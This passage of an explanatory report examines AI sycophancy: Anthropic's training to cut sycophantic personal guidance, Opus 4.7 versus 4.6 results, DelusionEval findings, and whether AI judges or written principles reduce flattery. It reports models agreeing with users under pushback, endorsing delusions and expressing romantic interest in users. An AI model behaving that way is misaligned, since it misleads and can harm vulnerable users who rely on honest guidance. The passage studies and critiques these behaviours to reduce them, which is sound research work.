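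Developers can also train a model on situations that invite agreement and reward it for holding its ground. OpenAI said it did this for GPT-5. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a similar effort in more detail. In a sample of conversations from March and April 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of those where people wanted personal guidance. The rate was 25% when they asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's reply and 9% when they didn't.

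Anthropic focused on conversations about relationships, the topic with the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It identified the ways people push back, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial scenarios around them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles.

To test the result, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as though the earlier replies were their own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in the other kinds of guidance, although Anthropic had built the scenarios only around relationships.

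This spread is the best evidence here against the whack-a-mole prediction, but it isn't strong. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed. A Claude model did the grading. If some of the test conversations were ones in which Opus 4.6 had failed, the comparison also favoured its successor. In DelusionEval, Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest in the user, in 27.0% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.7 could have become more willing to disagree with a user about a boyfriend while remaining prone to romantic talk with the user.

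### Replacing human ratings with principles and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues argue that if sycophancy comes from what raters prefer, their results support replacing human ratings with explicit rules or judgements from other models. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, an AI judge compares answers against written principles. A principle might require the judge to prefer the reply that doesn't endorse unsupported claims, even if the user would enjoy hearing them.

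Critics answer that an AI judge may still reward what people approve of. A judge trained to predict which answer people would choose is in effect a reward model, and it will favour flattery if they do. Even a judge that applies written principles has usually had preference training itself. OLMo 3's preference training, which relied largely on models' judgements, made it warmer but also more likely to question a user's premise. So AI judgement can pass on one part of sycophancy while reducing another, and the content of the principles probably matters more than whether a person or a machine applies them.

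OpenAI's experience doesn't settle this dispute. Cases of delusion continued after OpenAI trained some models to reason about a written specification before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment. But it apparently used the method on its reasoning models and not on GPT-4o, which produced most of the replies in the chat logs.

Luthra's result gives some reason for optimism about AI judges. A judge that reads a transcript from outside is in much the same position as the models that correctly criticised delusional claims seen in isolation. The gap that Yudkowsky and Soares find alarming would then be useful, because developers could use a model's criticism of delusions to train the model talking to the user. This would fail if the judge also became less critical when given the whole conversation, as a model does when it takes part in one.

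An experiment could separate the effect of using a human or AI judge from the effect of rewarding approval. Researchers would train three copies of one model, using human ratings for the first, an AI that predicts those ratings for the second, and an AI that applies a written rule against endorsing delusions for the third. If the wrong-reward reading is right, the first two should encourage delusions at similar rates and the third much less, including in long conversations if the training covered them. If the third did well on every kind of delusion in its training but encouraged unfamiliar kinds as often as the other two models did, the result would favour the missed-target reading.
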